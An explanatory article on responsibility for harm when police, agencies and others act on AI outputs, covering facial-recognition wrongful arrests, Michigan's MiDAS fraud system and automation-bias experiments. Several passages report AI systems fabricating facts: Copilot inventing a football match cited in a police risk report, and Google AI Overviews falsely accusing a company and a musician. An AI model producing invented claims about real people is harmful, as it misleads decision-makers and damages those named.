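# Who is responsible when an institution acts on an AI output and someone is harmed

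## What does it mean for AI harm to run through another institution's decision?

Police forces, employers, landlords, lenders and benefits agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whom to arrest, hire, house, lend to or pay. When an institution acts on a wrong output, a person can lose their liberty, a job or a home. The institution makes the decision, but another organisation, often a company that has never heard of the person, supplied the system it relied on. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators disagree about who is responsible for the harm. Some hold the institution mainly responsible, because it had the power to decide and the duty to decide well. Others also hold the company that built or sold the system responsible.

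### A wrong name, step by step

The following case is invented, but police have made real arrests like it. A camera in a jeweller's shop films a man stealing watches. The picture is dark and the man has half turned away. A detective uploads a still to a face-search tool, which compares it with several million driving-licence photographs and returns the closest ones, each with a similarity score. The top result is Hale, a warehouse worker who has never been in the shop. The detective looks at the two pictures, thinks they match and stops looking for anyone else. The detective then applies for an arrest warrant, writing that police have identified Hale as the thief but not explaining how. A judge reads the application, finds it sufficient and signs the warrant. Officers arrest Hale at home. He spends nine days in jail before his lawyer obtains the warehouse's time records, which show that he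 was at work forty miles away at the time of the theft.

The developer is the company that trained the face-recognition model. The supplier is the party that provides the AI tool or output to the institution, in this case a separate vendor that built the search product on that model and licensed it to the police. A developer that sells directly is also the supplier. The police force and the court are both institutions that act on the output. Hale is the assessed person, the one the output is about. He had no dealings with either company and did not know that the tool existed. Two intervening decisions, the detective's and the judge's, came between the supplier's work and Hale's jailing.

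Actual supply chains are more complicated than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 large model providers and used public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The paper calls one organisation "upstream" of another when the first provides something that materially enables the second's AI work. It treats the supply chain as a network because a company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another.

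Hale would not have been jailed without the wrong match, which makes the match a but-for cause of his jailing. The judge's signature, the shop's camera and the theft are but-for causes too. Because but-for causes go back indefinitely, the law limits liability to those that are also proximate causes, meaning those it treats as close enough to the harm. This closeness has little to do with time or distance. Much of the legal argument about AI suppliers is over whether decisions like the detective's make the supplier too remote from the harm to be liable.

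### How this differs from harm to users and harm by criminals

A driver hurt when their car brakes for a shadow is the tool's user. Users have usually chosen the product and can usually stop using it, but Hale could do neither. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from press reports, and found they needed separate categories for people in his position. "Participants" encounter an AI system while seeking something else, such as a job. The "public" are harmed in ordinary civic processes that nobody can opt out of, and an arrest belongs in this category.

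*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) coded 499 incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and found that most harmed people or groups who had not interacted with the system. By contrast, it reports that an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents found that the direct user was harmed in the vast majority. Neither figure measures how common cases like Hale's are. The outsiders in the 499 incidents include people shown in deepfakes without their knowledge, whom a malicious user harmed without any institution making a decision about them.

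Malicious use is a large category of its own. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and placed 43% of them under malicious actors and misuse. For each incident they recorded who suffered the harm, who provided the system and who deployed it, a "deployer" being roughly what is here an institution. They had no label for harm that passed through an institution's decision, so their data give no count of it. In the main analysis they also left out the makers of components such as general-purpose models; on that scheme the developer in Hale's case would drop out of the record and only the vendor and the police would remain. (Adding the upstream companies back did not change their results, which concerned what firms disclose to investors.)

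Unlike a fraudster who clones a voice and breaks the law to take a victim's money, the detective was trying to catch the thief and had lawful power to have someone jailed. The detective also owed duties to Hale directly and could have checked the match with one call to the warehouse. Both sides of the dispute can use these facts. A vendor can argue that it sold an investigative aid to trained officials whose job is to check, and that it had every reason to expect them to do so. Hale's lawyer can answer that police bought the tool to act on its results, and that a software error would not have harmed Hale without the state's power to jail people.

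### Three kinds of supply

The vendor in Hale's case sold a tool built for the decision, or at least for a step toward it. Companies that score tenants for landlords or rank job applicants for employers sell such tools too. These suppliers know who their customers are and roughly how those customers will use a result. A face recognition vendor, for example, can test its tool on dark, half-turned faces, set a score below which the tool returns no name, and write limits on use into the contract.

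Suppose instead that the detective had pasted three witness statements into a general-purpose AI assistant and asked which of four suspects they fitted best. The assistant's developer sells it for drafting, coding and answering questions, and may never have considered its use for choosing between suspects. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual chain as a developer who trains a model, a deployer who adapts it to a particular use, and a user who obtains the output. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. In the detective's case, nobody had adapted the assistant to the task, so nobody had tested it for that use.

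An institution can also act on an AI output that a company published to everyone. A search engine places an AI-written summary above its results, and the summary wrongly states that Hale was convicted of theft. A licensing officer reads it and refuses him a taxi licence. The search company has no contract with the licensing office and may never learn of the refusal. It cannot train the officer or restrict how the office uses the summary. It does control what its system publishes about named people, and any argument that it is responsible has to start from that control.

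The boundaries depend on the supplier's conduct. A vendor that uses a general-purpose assistant to build a product for detectives has made a tool for detectives' decisions, whatever the underlying model was for. A developer that advertises its assistant to police forces has partly done the same.

### Two senses of "not targeted"

Suppliers often answer that they never targeted the person who was harmed. This can mean that the developer did not intend that use of its system, or that it did not have that person in mind. In Hale's case, only the second is true of the face-search vendor, which built its product to find suspects but had nobody in particular in mind. The developer of the general-purpose assistant had neither the use nor the person in mind. The search company behind the published summary was not thinking of licensing decisions, and no employee singled Hale out, but its system produced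 a false sentence that named him.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft form for reporting AI incidents. It has checkboxes for the system's intended use, such as facial recognition and hiring, and a separate field for its actual use. It also has fields for the numbers of users and non-users affected. From these answers, an investigator could tell whether the system was used for something other than its intended purpose and whether people other than its users were harmed, but not what the developer had foreseen.

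Not aiming at the person is the weaker of the two excuses. Someone who throws bricks off a roof is at fault when one hits a passer-by, even if they aimed at nobody. Not intending the use is a stronger excuse because it bears on what the developer could expect, but a developer can foresee a use it never wanted. Li and colleagues used the label "unanticipated use" only for cases where a developer failed to anticipate a *plausible* use, and applied it just six times. That low count is poor evidence that developers foresee nearly everything, because press reports rarely reveal what a company considered before release.

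*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that the more specific a party's intentions were about the particular output, the more culpable that party is. A party with only a vague intention is less culpable but still responsible. A vendor who wanted police to find suspects would then be less culpable than an officer who wanted Hale arrested regardless of the evidence. This account works better for blame than for compensation, because a claim in negligence, the ordinary civil claim for carelessness, does not require intent.

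### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue over whether the vendor is responsible for Hale's nine days may mean different things by "responsible". The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which Deborah Johnson reproduces in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, because that was his job. He got drunk every night and lost the ship, though he maintained that winter storms were responsible. Doctors judged him sane enough to be responsible for his actions, and a court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. The word refers in turn to a role, a cause, a mental capacity and a legal liability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI. It takes capacity for granted and uses four senses: causal, role,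 legal and moral responsibility.

A party is causally responsible for a harm if its conduct was one of the causes, even if it was not the main one. Porter and colleagues test for this by asking whether the conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Conduct can pass this test without being a but-for cause. If tools from two vendors had each returned Hale's name, and either result would have satisfied the detective, neither result would be a but-for cause, because Hale would have been jailed without it. Each would still be a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to jail him.

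Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a detective's duty to investigate, a judge's duty to scrutinise the application, and a vendor's duty to test what it sells. Porter and colleagues add that whoever assigns such a duty should state it clearly, fit it to the context, make sure the holder can carry it out, and avoid conflicts with the holder's other duties. For example, a common contract term tells officers to verify every match, but they cannot carry out that duty if they have no time to verify or no information about how often the tool errs.

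To be legally responsible for harm is to be liable to punishment or to paying compensation. In common-law countries, someone claiming negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Some liability is strict, which means it requires no fault. In Johnson's example, a company pays for a defect in its product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. A supplier can therefore be legally responsible without being morally to blame.

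For moral responsibility, Porter and colleagues ask whether the party caused the outcome, could in practice have done otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If so, it is fair to demand the party's reasons. To be blamed, the party must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care people owe one another. A vendor might escape blame, even though its product named Hale, if it had tested the tool on poor images, published the error rates and refused customers who ignored them. It would be to blame if its sales staff had told the police that matches needed no checking. No legal system recognises an AI system as a person, so the tool itself cannot owe legal duties or be liable. Porter and colleagues also hold that it is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Institutions can bear both legal and moral responsibility, since the law treats them as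 persons and most philosophers who write on the subject accept them as moral agents.

### Blame for the past and duties for the future

Blame and liability concern what has already happened to Hale. Someone must also clear his arrest record, and someone must keep the tool from contributing to another arrest like his. Those duties can fall on a party that did nothing wrong, because only that party can perform them. If only the vendor can change the score at which the tool returns a name, the vendor has a reason to change it once it learns of the error, whoever was at fault for the arrest.

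*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns this forward-looking kind of duty. It surveyed 272 experts on who is responsible for *addressing* various AI risks, on a scale from "not at all" to "primarily". The experts rated developers of general-purpose AI highest and also gave high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and affected people "moderate" at most. The result supports asking developers to do more to prevent harm, but it does not establish that a developer is to blame for a given arrest, and citing it in a lawsuit as though it did would be a mistake.

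The political philosopher Iris Marion Young drew a related distinction between liability for a wrong and a "social connection" responsibility for changing structures that produce injustice. In *Two forms of responsibility*, Beck (2020) agrees that structural injustice calls for a new conception of responsibility but rejects several of the assumptions Young used to separate the two models. Both kinds of responsibility can apply in a case like Hale's, where a court can order the police to pay while the vendor still owes a repair.

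### Two parties, each fully responsible

How responsible each party is depends on what it did, what it knew and how it contributed, so the detective's responsibility is not subtracted from the vendor's, and both can be highly responsible. Suppose the vendor knew its tool failed on dark images and concealed this, and the detective had Hale's time records on the desk and never opened them. Each did something seriously wrong that contributed to the arrest. The vendor's concealment is no reason to think better of the detective, who had the records all along, and the detective's laziness does not make the concealment any less dishonest.

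Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* defends a strong version of this idea. A person who intentionally creates the conditions for someone else's free act, and thereby causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act without being the only one to blame. The argument applies to a supplier that intended to cause wrongful arrests, but hardly any supplier does. The case for blaming a merely careless supplier has to rest on what it could foresee and what it owed to people like Hale.

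*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that no single party controls the whole chain, so a rule that places every obligation on one party makes it answer for things it could neither know nor control. This is a good objection to making the vendor, or the police, answer for everything, but it leaves room to hold each of them fully accountable for its own part.

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If Hale lost nine days' wages, he can recover that amount only once, so whatever the vendor pays reduces what the police force has to pay.

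## What happened in the documented cases?

In most publicly known cases, the person harmed sued the institution that acted on the AI output, not the company that built the tool. The main exceptions involve a Michigan benefits system and Google's search summaries. Much of the detail comes from court complaints, in which a plaintiff's lawyers choose what to allege, and from statements by institutions defending their own conduct.

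### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota, while surveillance cameras filmed her. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case open and had bought access to Clearview AI, a face-search tool whose developer collected billions of photographs from the internet. According to Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, the tool returned "a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps". Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police gave the result to Fargo police, who had asked for it.

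West Fargo had searched the photograph on a fake identity card, not the surveillance footage. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photos as well. He added that the person using a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. If the fraudster had put a stranger's photograph on the card, Clearview could have identified the stranger correctly and the police would still have had the wrong suspect. It is therefore uncertain whether the algorithm was faulty, but the case is good evidence that detectives misunderstood what a result meant.

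A Fargo detective checked the match by comparing the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driving-licence photograph, according to local television reporting cited in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). But a face-search tool selects people because they look like the picture, so a second look at the face adds little independent evidence. Lipps alleges that even this comparison should have ruled her out, because her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video.

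Police could have tested the match without relying on her face. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Nate Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group, told A&E that police had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA and could also have sought a warrant for Lipps's phone location. Fargo police had not sent the surveillance photos to the state intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in face recognition. Sottile reports that when they did so in March 2026, the centre returned other potential suspects. West Fargo detectives, who had run the original search, decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

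A North Dakota judge signed a warrant for Lipps's arrest on 1 July 2025. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports Lipps's allegations that the detective who requested it, Lucas Heck, did not disclose that the match came from the fake card and left out a standard caution that such results are leads for investigators to corroborate and do not identify anyone. Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, defended the arrest in a statement that KFGO carried, pointing out that the warrant meant a court had found probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. His point has some force, since a judge is supposed to be an independent check on the police. It has much less if Lipps's allegations are true, because the judge could not weigh weaknesses that the application did not mention.

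US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers flew her to North Dakota, where she entered the Cass County jail on 30 October. She could not pay a $100,000 bond. According to the police timeline in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), Fargo police did not know she was in local custody until 5 December. A week later they learned that her lawyer had bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. They interviewed her on 19 December. On 23 December the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days in custody.

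It is harder to say how many of those days the match caused. Lipps acknowledges in her complaint that Tennessee authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Fargo police told CNN they could not determine whether the delay came from the probation case or from her contesting extradition. Her lawyers say an email sent to North Dakota officials on the day of her arrest gave her location. The 55 days in Cass County are easier to connect to the warrant, but part of that delay had an ordinary administrative cause. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to notify his department when someone arrested on one of its warrants arrived in jail.

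While in jail, Lipps lost her home, her car and her dog. She says that jail staff denied her medication and her dentures for long periods, and that she left with four cents and no winter coat. The police dispute her account of how she left. Zibolski said that a detective offered to pay for a hotel room and arrange a ride, that she declined both, and that the jail gives winter clothing to people who ask. The founder of a local charity drove her to Chicago, where her family met her.

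Zibolski at first defended his department's safeguards. A week later he acknowledged errors and apologised for their effect on public trust, but he did not apologise to Lipps, because the fraud investigation was still open. He said he would not have allowed detectives to use West Fargo's system had he known about it. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists new temporary rules. Only the criminal investigation division may use face recognition, a unit commander must approve and track each search, and a state or federal body must run it. Detectives may not use another department's system.

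Lipps sued for $10 million in federal court in September 2026. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) names the defendants as the city of Fargo and Heck. Lipps accuses them of false arrest, false imprisonment and malicious prosecution, and the department of failing to train and supervise officers who used face recognition. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

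Neither Clearview nor West Fargo is a defendant. West Fargo can point out that it passed on a lead and charged nobody. Clearview can point to the disclaimer about reliability that its search results carry, which ACLU of Ohio noted in a brief in an unrelated murder case. But the disclaimer shows that Clearview knew police might rely on its results too heavily. Clearview also had reason to expect police to use its product, since a settlement with the ACLU bars it from selling its database to most private businesses. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that police are adopting AI so quickly that agencies have little to go on except "vendor promises". He also said that most mistakes involving AI in policing involve human error.

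### Arrests in Kentucky and Nevada

Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit has produced an early ruling on how far police may rely on a face recognition match. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, were investigating an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque when face recognition identified Osorio as a match. They arrested and jailed him, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, alleging that Kilmer had not adequately verified Osorio's identity. His complaint states that department policy allowed officers to use face recognition matches only as leads, not to establish a suspect's identity.

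Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, a US doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. As ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, he wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

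At this stage of the case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer can raise immunity again once there is evidence. The reasoning still matters for cases like Lipps's, because a judge's signature may not protect a detective who obtained it by leaving out how weak the identification was. The ruling concerns the detective's duties and does not decide whether the company behind the software owed Osorio anything.

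In 2023 a face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Casino security called the police. Killinger showed identification in his own name, but the officer suspected that the documents were false and arrested him for trespassing. Fingerprints taken at the jail showed that he was not the banned man. His lawsuit concerns the police's reliance on the casino's match. Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that in September 2026 the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, joined his side.

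The casino used the system to decide whom to keep out, and it also gave the result to the police. West Fargo's police were in a similar position when they passed on Lipps's name. In both cases, the officers who made the decision received a conclusion from an organisation they had reason to trust, but they hadn't seen how the search worked or what picture it started from. The officer in Killinger's case had less excuse than most for not checking, because Killinger was standing in front of him with his papers.

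### What the count of wrongful arrests can show

The ACLU counts people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over a dozen, and Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) gives the ACLU's figure as at least fifteen. Both articles cover Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for him in July, names the city of Jacksonville Beach and Scott O'Connell, the officer who swore the statement supporting the arrest warrant. Dillon wants compensation for his bond, legal fees and lost income, and a court order changing how the agencies use face recognition.

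In one of the earliest documented cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over a theft of watches two years before. Face recognition software had flagged his driving-licence photograph as a likely match for the thief in the shop's video. Police then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft, so her choice added little independent confirmation to the software's match. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit and agreed not to make arrests based on face recognition results alone. The software's supplier was not part of the settlement.

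Fifteen is a minimum, and the true number is probably much higher. A case is counted only if the person learns that police used face recognition, which warrant applications often leave out, and can prove that the match was wrong. Lipps had bank records, and Osorio could show that he was elsewhere. Someone who had no alibi, or who accepted a plea bargain to get out of jail, would be unlikely to be counted. The count also can't show how often police searches go wrong, because nobody has reliable national figures for the number of searches or the arrests that followed them. A police force could run thousands of useful searches for each known wrongful arrest, or could have made many wrongful arrests that nobody has traced to the software.

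The tally is better evidence about how these mistakes happen. In Fargo, Florence and Detroit, the police had ways to test the match, and officers allegedly went ahead without using them. This supports the view that the institution is mainly responsible. It does not clear the suppliers, because lawsuits against police focus on police failures. A plaintiff who has not sued the software company has less reason to investigate how it tested its product or what its sales staff promised.

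### An invented football match

West Midlands Police, in England, relied on Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant not built for police decisions. In October 2025 the force prepared a report on the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report went to the Safety Advisory Group, in which the city council, the police, the other emergency services and the club consider safety at the ground. Its evidence about Maccabi's supporters included an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. Copilot had generated the false reference, and nobody at the force noticed the error before the report went out. The group decided that no Maccabi supporters should attend.

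The force was slow to find the source of the error. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee in January 2026 that the false match had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI for this work. Days later he wrote to the committee to correct his evidence, saying that an officer had used Copilot. If he could not trace a sentence in his own force's report while preparing for a parliamentary hearing, the supporters affected by the ban had even less chance of doing so.

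The police inspectorate reviewed the force's work, and the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, reported its findings to the Commons on 14 January. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector, found that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment, with officers looking for evidence to support a ban instead of using the evidence to decide whether they needed one. They had overstated the danger that Maccabi's supporters posed and understated the danger those supporters faced. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies. Mahmood told the Commons that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who retired two days later.

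The force also relied heavily on the violence in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. That violence was real, and some of it involved Maccabi supporters, but Dutch police disputed important parts of the British account, including how many officers they had deployed. West Midlands Police also had intelligence that some local people intended to attack the visitors. The group might well have barred the supporters on this evidence alone. If so, the invented West Ham match was not a but-for cause of the ban, although it made a weak assessment look better supported than it was.

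Microsoft said that Copilot tells users they are dealing with an AI system and encourages them to review the sources it links to. An officer who looked up the fixture would have found the mistake within minutes. The force was also preparing official advice that would restrict where people could go, a task Microsoft had not designed Copilot for. But an assistant that answers factual questions will sometimes invent facts, and looking up a sporting fixture is an ordinary use of it. Microsoft could have expected the error without expecting it to help support anything like the ban.

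### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency handed much more of the decision to software. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. FAST Enterprises built the system, and CSG Government Solutions helped the state manage the project. In many cases MiDAS issued the finding of fraud and started collecting money without any official looking at the case, whereas a face-search tool only gives an official a lead.

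MiDAS compared workers' reports to the agency with their employers' reports. When the two disagreed, it sent the worker a short questionnaire, often to an online account that people no longer claiming benefits had no reason to check. A worker who did not answer in time received a finding of fraud. In some cases, the system also spread income across a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits in the second half, could look like someone who had worked throughout and hidden the wages.

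The agency demanded repayment of the benefits, a penalty of up to four times their value, and interest, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people went bankrupt. Under pressure from a federal lawsuit and from Congress, the agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. Employees made the process better, but they still approved or issued thousands of false accusations, so human review was a poor safeguard.

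The state paid most of the known compensation. It refunded about $21 million that it had wrongly collected. In 2022, in a case led by Grant Bauserman, the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could claim damages from the state if it violated their rights under the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

In a separate federal case, Patti Jo Cahoo and other workers sued agency officials and the contractors, FAST and CSG. They argued that MiDAS had deprived them of property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to answer. The contractors replied that the constitutional right to due process restrains the government, not private companies like them. In 2018 the trial judge let the due-process claims against the companies proceed because the workers had plausibly alleged that the companies acted together with the state. The next year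 a federal appeals court also let the due-process claim against the agency's officials proceed. The case produced no judgment holding either company liable.

The contractors had a closer connection to the harm than Clearview had to Lipps's arrest. They worked on a system designed for this decision, and because its findings were automated, no official could catch a mistake afterwards. In their defence, the agency commissioned the system, set the policy the system carried out and kept using it while complaints accumulated. An inquiry into the contractors' share of responsibility would need to establish who chose the income-spreading method and the rule about unanswered questionnaires, and who knew how those choices worked in practice.

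### False statements in search results

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for defamation in its home state in 2025 over an AI Overview, one of Google's AI-written search summaries. The company says the summary contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the accusation. Google acknowledged that mistakes can happen with new technology and said it acted quickly to fix this one after learning of it.

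In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. A Google AI Overview had wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender, apparently after confusing him with another man of the same surname. The First Nation apologised when it learned of the error. MacIsaac has sued Google.

Both plaintiffs sued the supplier instead of the customers or the concert's organiser. One reason is that customers and organisers may usually cancel an order or an event, subject to their contracts, whereas police may not arrest someone without probable cause. The First Nation may have been hasty, but it was trying to protect its community and had no general duty to investigate MacIsaac as a detective must investigate a suspect. Google had also published the accusation in its own search results, while Clearview gave a possible match to a police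 department, whose officers turned it into an accusation.

Wolf River and MacIsaac were also fortunate to learn why they had lost business, because the people who pulled out told them about the summary. A landlord who reads something similar about an applicant can just not reply, and the applicant would never know that the summary had affected the decision.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The deadliest case is among the least certain. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. *Newsweek* described press reports in November in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late that month the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there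 is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that humans make the final decisions and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The strike cannot support a conclusion about any supplier's responsibility until investigators establish whether an AI output identified the school as a target or failed to correct an old record. Amodei's answer does show that a developer may know little about how its model is used inside another company's system.

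### The cases compared

The table leaves out lawsuits against suppliers of software that screens people for employers and landlords, such as those against Workday and CoreLogic.

| Case | AI output | Who acted on it | Harm | Claims and payments | Claim against the AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipps, North Dakota | Possible face match from a fake identity card | Fargo police, then a judge | 163 days in custody; loss of home, car and dog | $10 million lawsuit against Fargo and a detective; the city denies the claims | No |
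| Osorio, Kentucky | Face match in a cheque fraud case | Florence police | Arrest and jail | Lawsuit against a detective; judge refused to dismiss it | None known |
| Killinger, Nevada | Casino's match to a banned man | Reno police | Arrest and jail | Lawsuit over police reliance on the match | None known |
| Dillon, Florida | Face match | Jacksonville Beach police | Arrest, legal costs and lost income | Lawsuit against the city and an officer | None known |
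| Williams, Michigan | Match to a driving-licence photograph | Detroit police | Arrest and jail | Detroit paid $300,000 | No |
| Maccabi supporters, England | Football match invented by Copilot | West Midlands Police, then the Safety Advisory Group | Ban from a match, which also rested on other evidence | Chief constable retired; no known compensation | None known |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Automated findings of benefit fraud | State unemployment agency | False accusations, penalties and seized income | State refunded about $21 million and settled for $20 million | Yes, against FAST and CSG; no judgment holding them liable |
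| Wolf River Electric, Minnesota | False search summary about a lawsuit | Customers | Cancelled contracts | Defamation lawsuit | Yes, against Google |
| MacIsaac, Canada | False search summary about sexual offences | Concert organiser | Cancelled concert and damage to reputation | Organiser apologised; lawsuit | Yes, against Google |
| Minab, Iran | Unknown; AI's role is disputed | US military | About 120 children killed | Pentagon findings unpublished in late November 2026 | None known |

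## How far does an AI output sway the people who receive it?

Suppliers often respond to a complaint by pointing out that a person made the final decision. This argument is strongest when the person weighed the output against other evidence and could have decided either way. The more a decision-maker merely passes an output on, the weaker the claim that the institution decided independently. The detective in Hale's case, who compared two pictures and stopped looking, added very little to the output. Influence also matters for causation, since an output that changed nobody's decision was not a but-for cause of the harm.

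How often people agree with an AI output is a poor measure of its influence, because they might have reached the same conclusion without it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which reports an experiment with simulated parole decisions, used agreement with the AI to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But people who carefully check a correct recommendation and then accept it also count as agreeing. Studies are more informative when they compare people who see an output with similar people who don't, or examine what people do when the output is wrong.

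### Experiments on hiring, lending and policing

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants read a job description and five CVs, then had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) with equally good CVs. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control their bias. Some were about as biased as real language models had been in the team's own tests, and others favoured one group every time.

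For well-paid jobs, participants without AI chose a white majority about 49% of the time. When recommendations favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases, participants favoured them in 75%. This rose to 90% when the tool recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other group. The recommendations had a similar influence on choices for low-paid jobs. A low opinion of the tool gave participants limited protection from its influence. When it recommended only the other group for well-paid jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates.

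Participants mostly followed even the most lopsided recommendations, which is a little worse than Wilson's conclusion, quoted in HR Dive, that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". But the candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the tool, and no single choice was clearly a mistake. The discrimination appeared only across many choices, so a company's recruiters could each choose a qualified person and together reproduce the tool's bias. The experiment does not show that people would follow a tool against strong evidence, and no real applicant's job depended on the result.

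Professionals with money at stake behaved differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would repay. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans.

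Most of these professionals would have earned more by always following either tool. Yet even when one applicant's grade was well above the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. But even a weak influence on each decision can do considerable harm to a group. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. With the generic tool, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

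Experiments with police are scarce. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested a tool for predicting crime hotspots on 12 retired Dutch officers. It used retired officers because serving ones were reluctant to take part during the debate over the EU's AI Act. Twelve people are too few to estimate how often police defer to software. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites a 2020 field study of London officers using live face recognition, who judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. The study covered one force and an early system, but it is more informative than the Dutch experiment because the officers were doing real police work.

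### Judges who see risk scores

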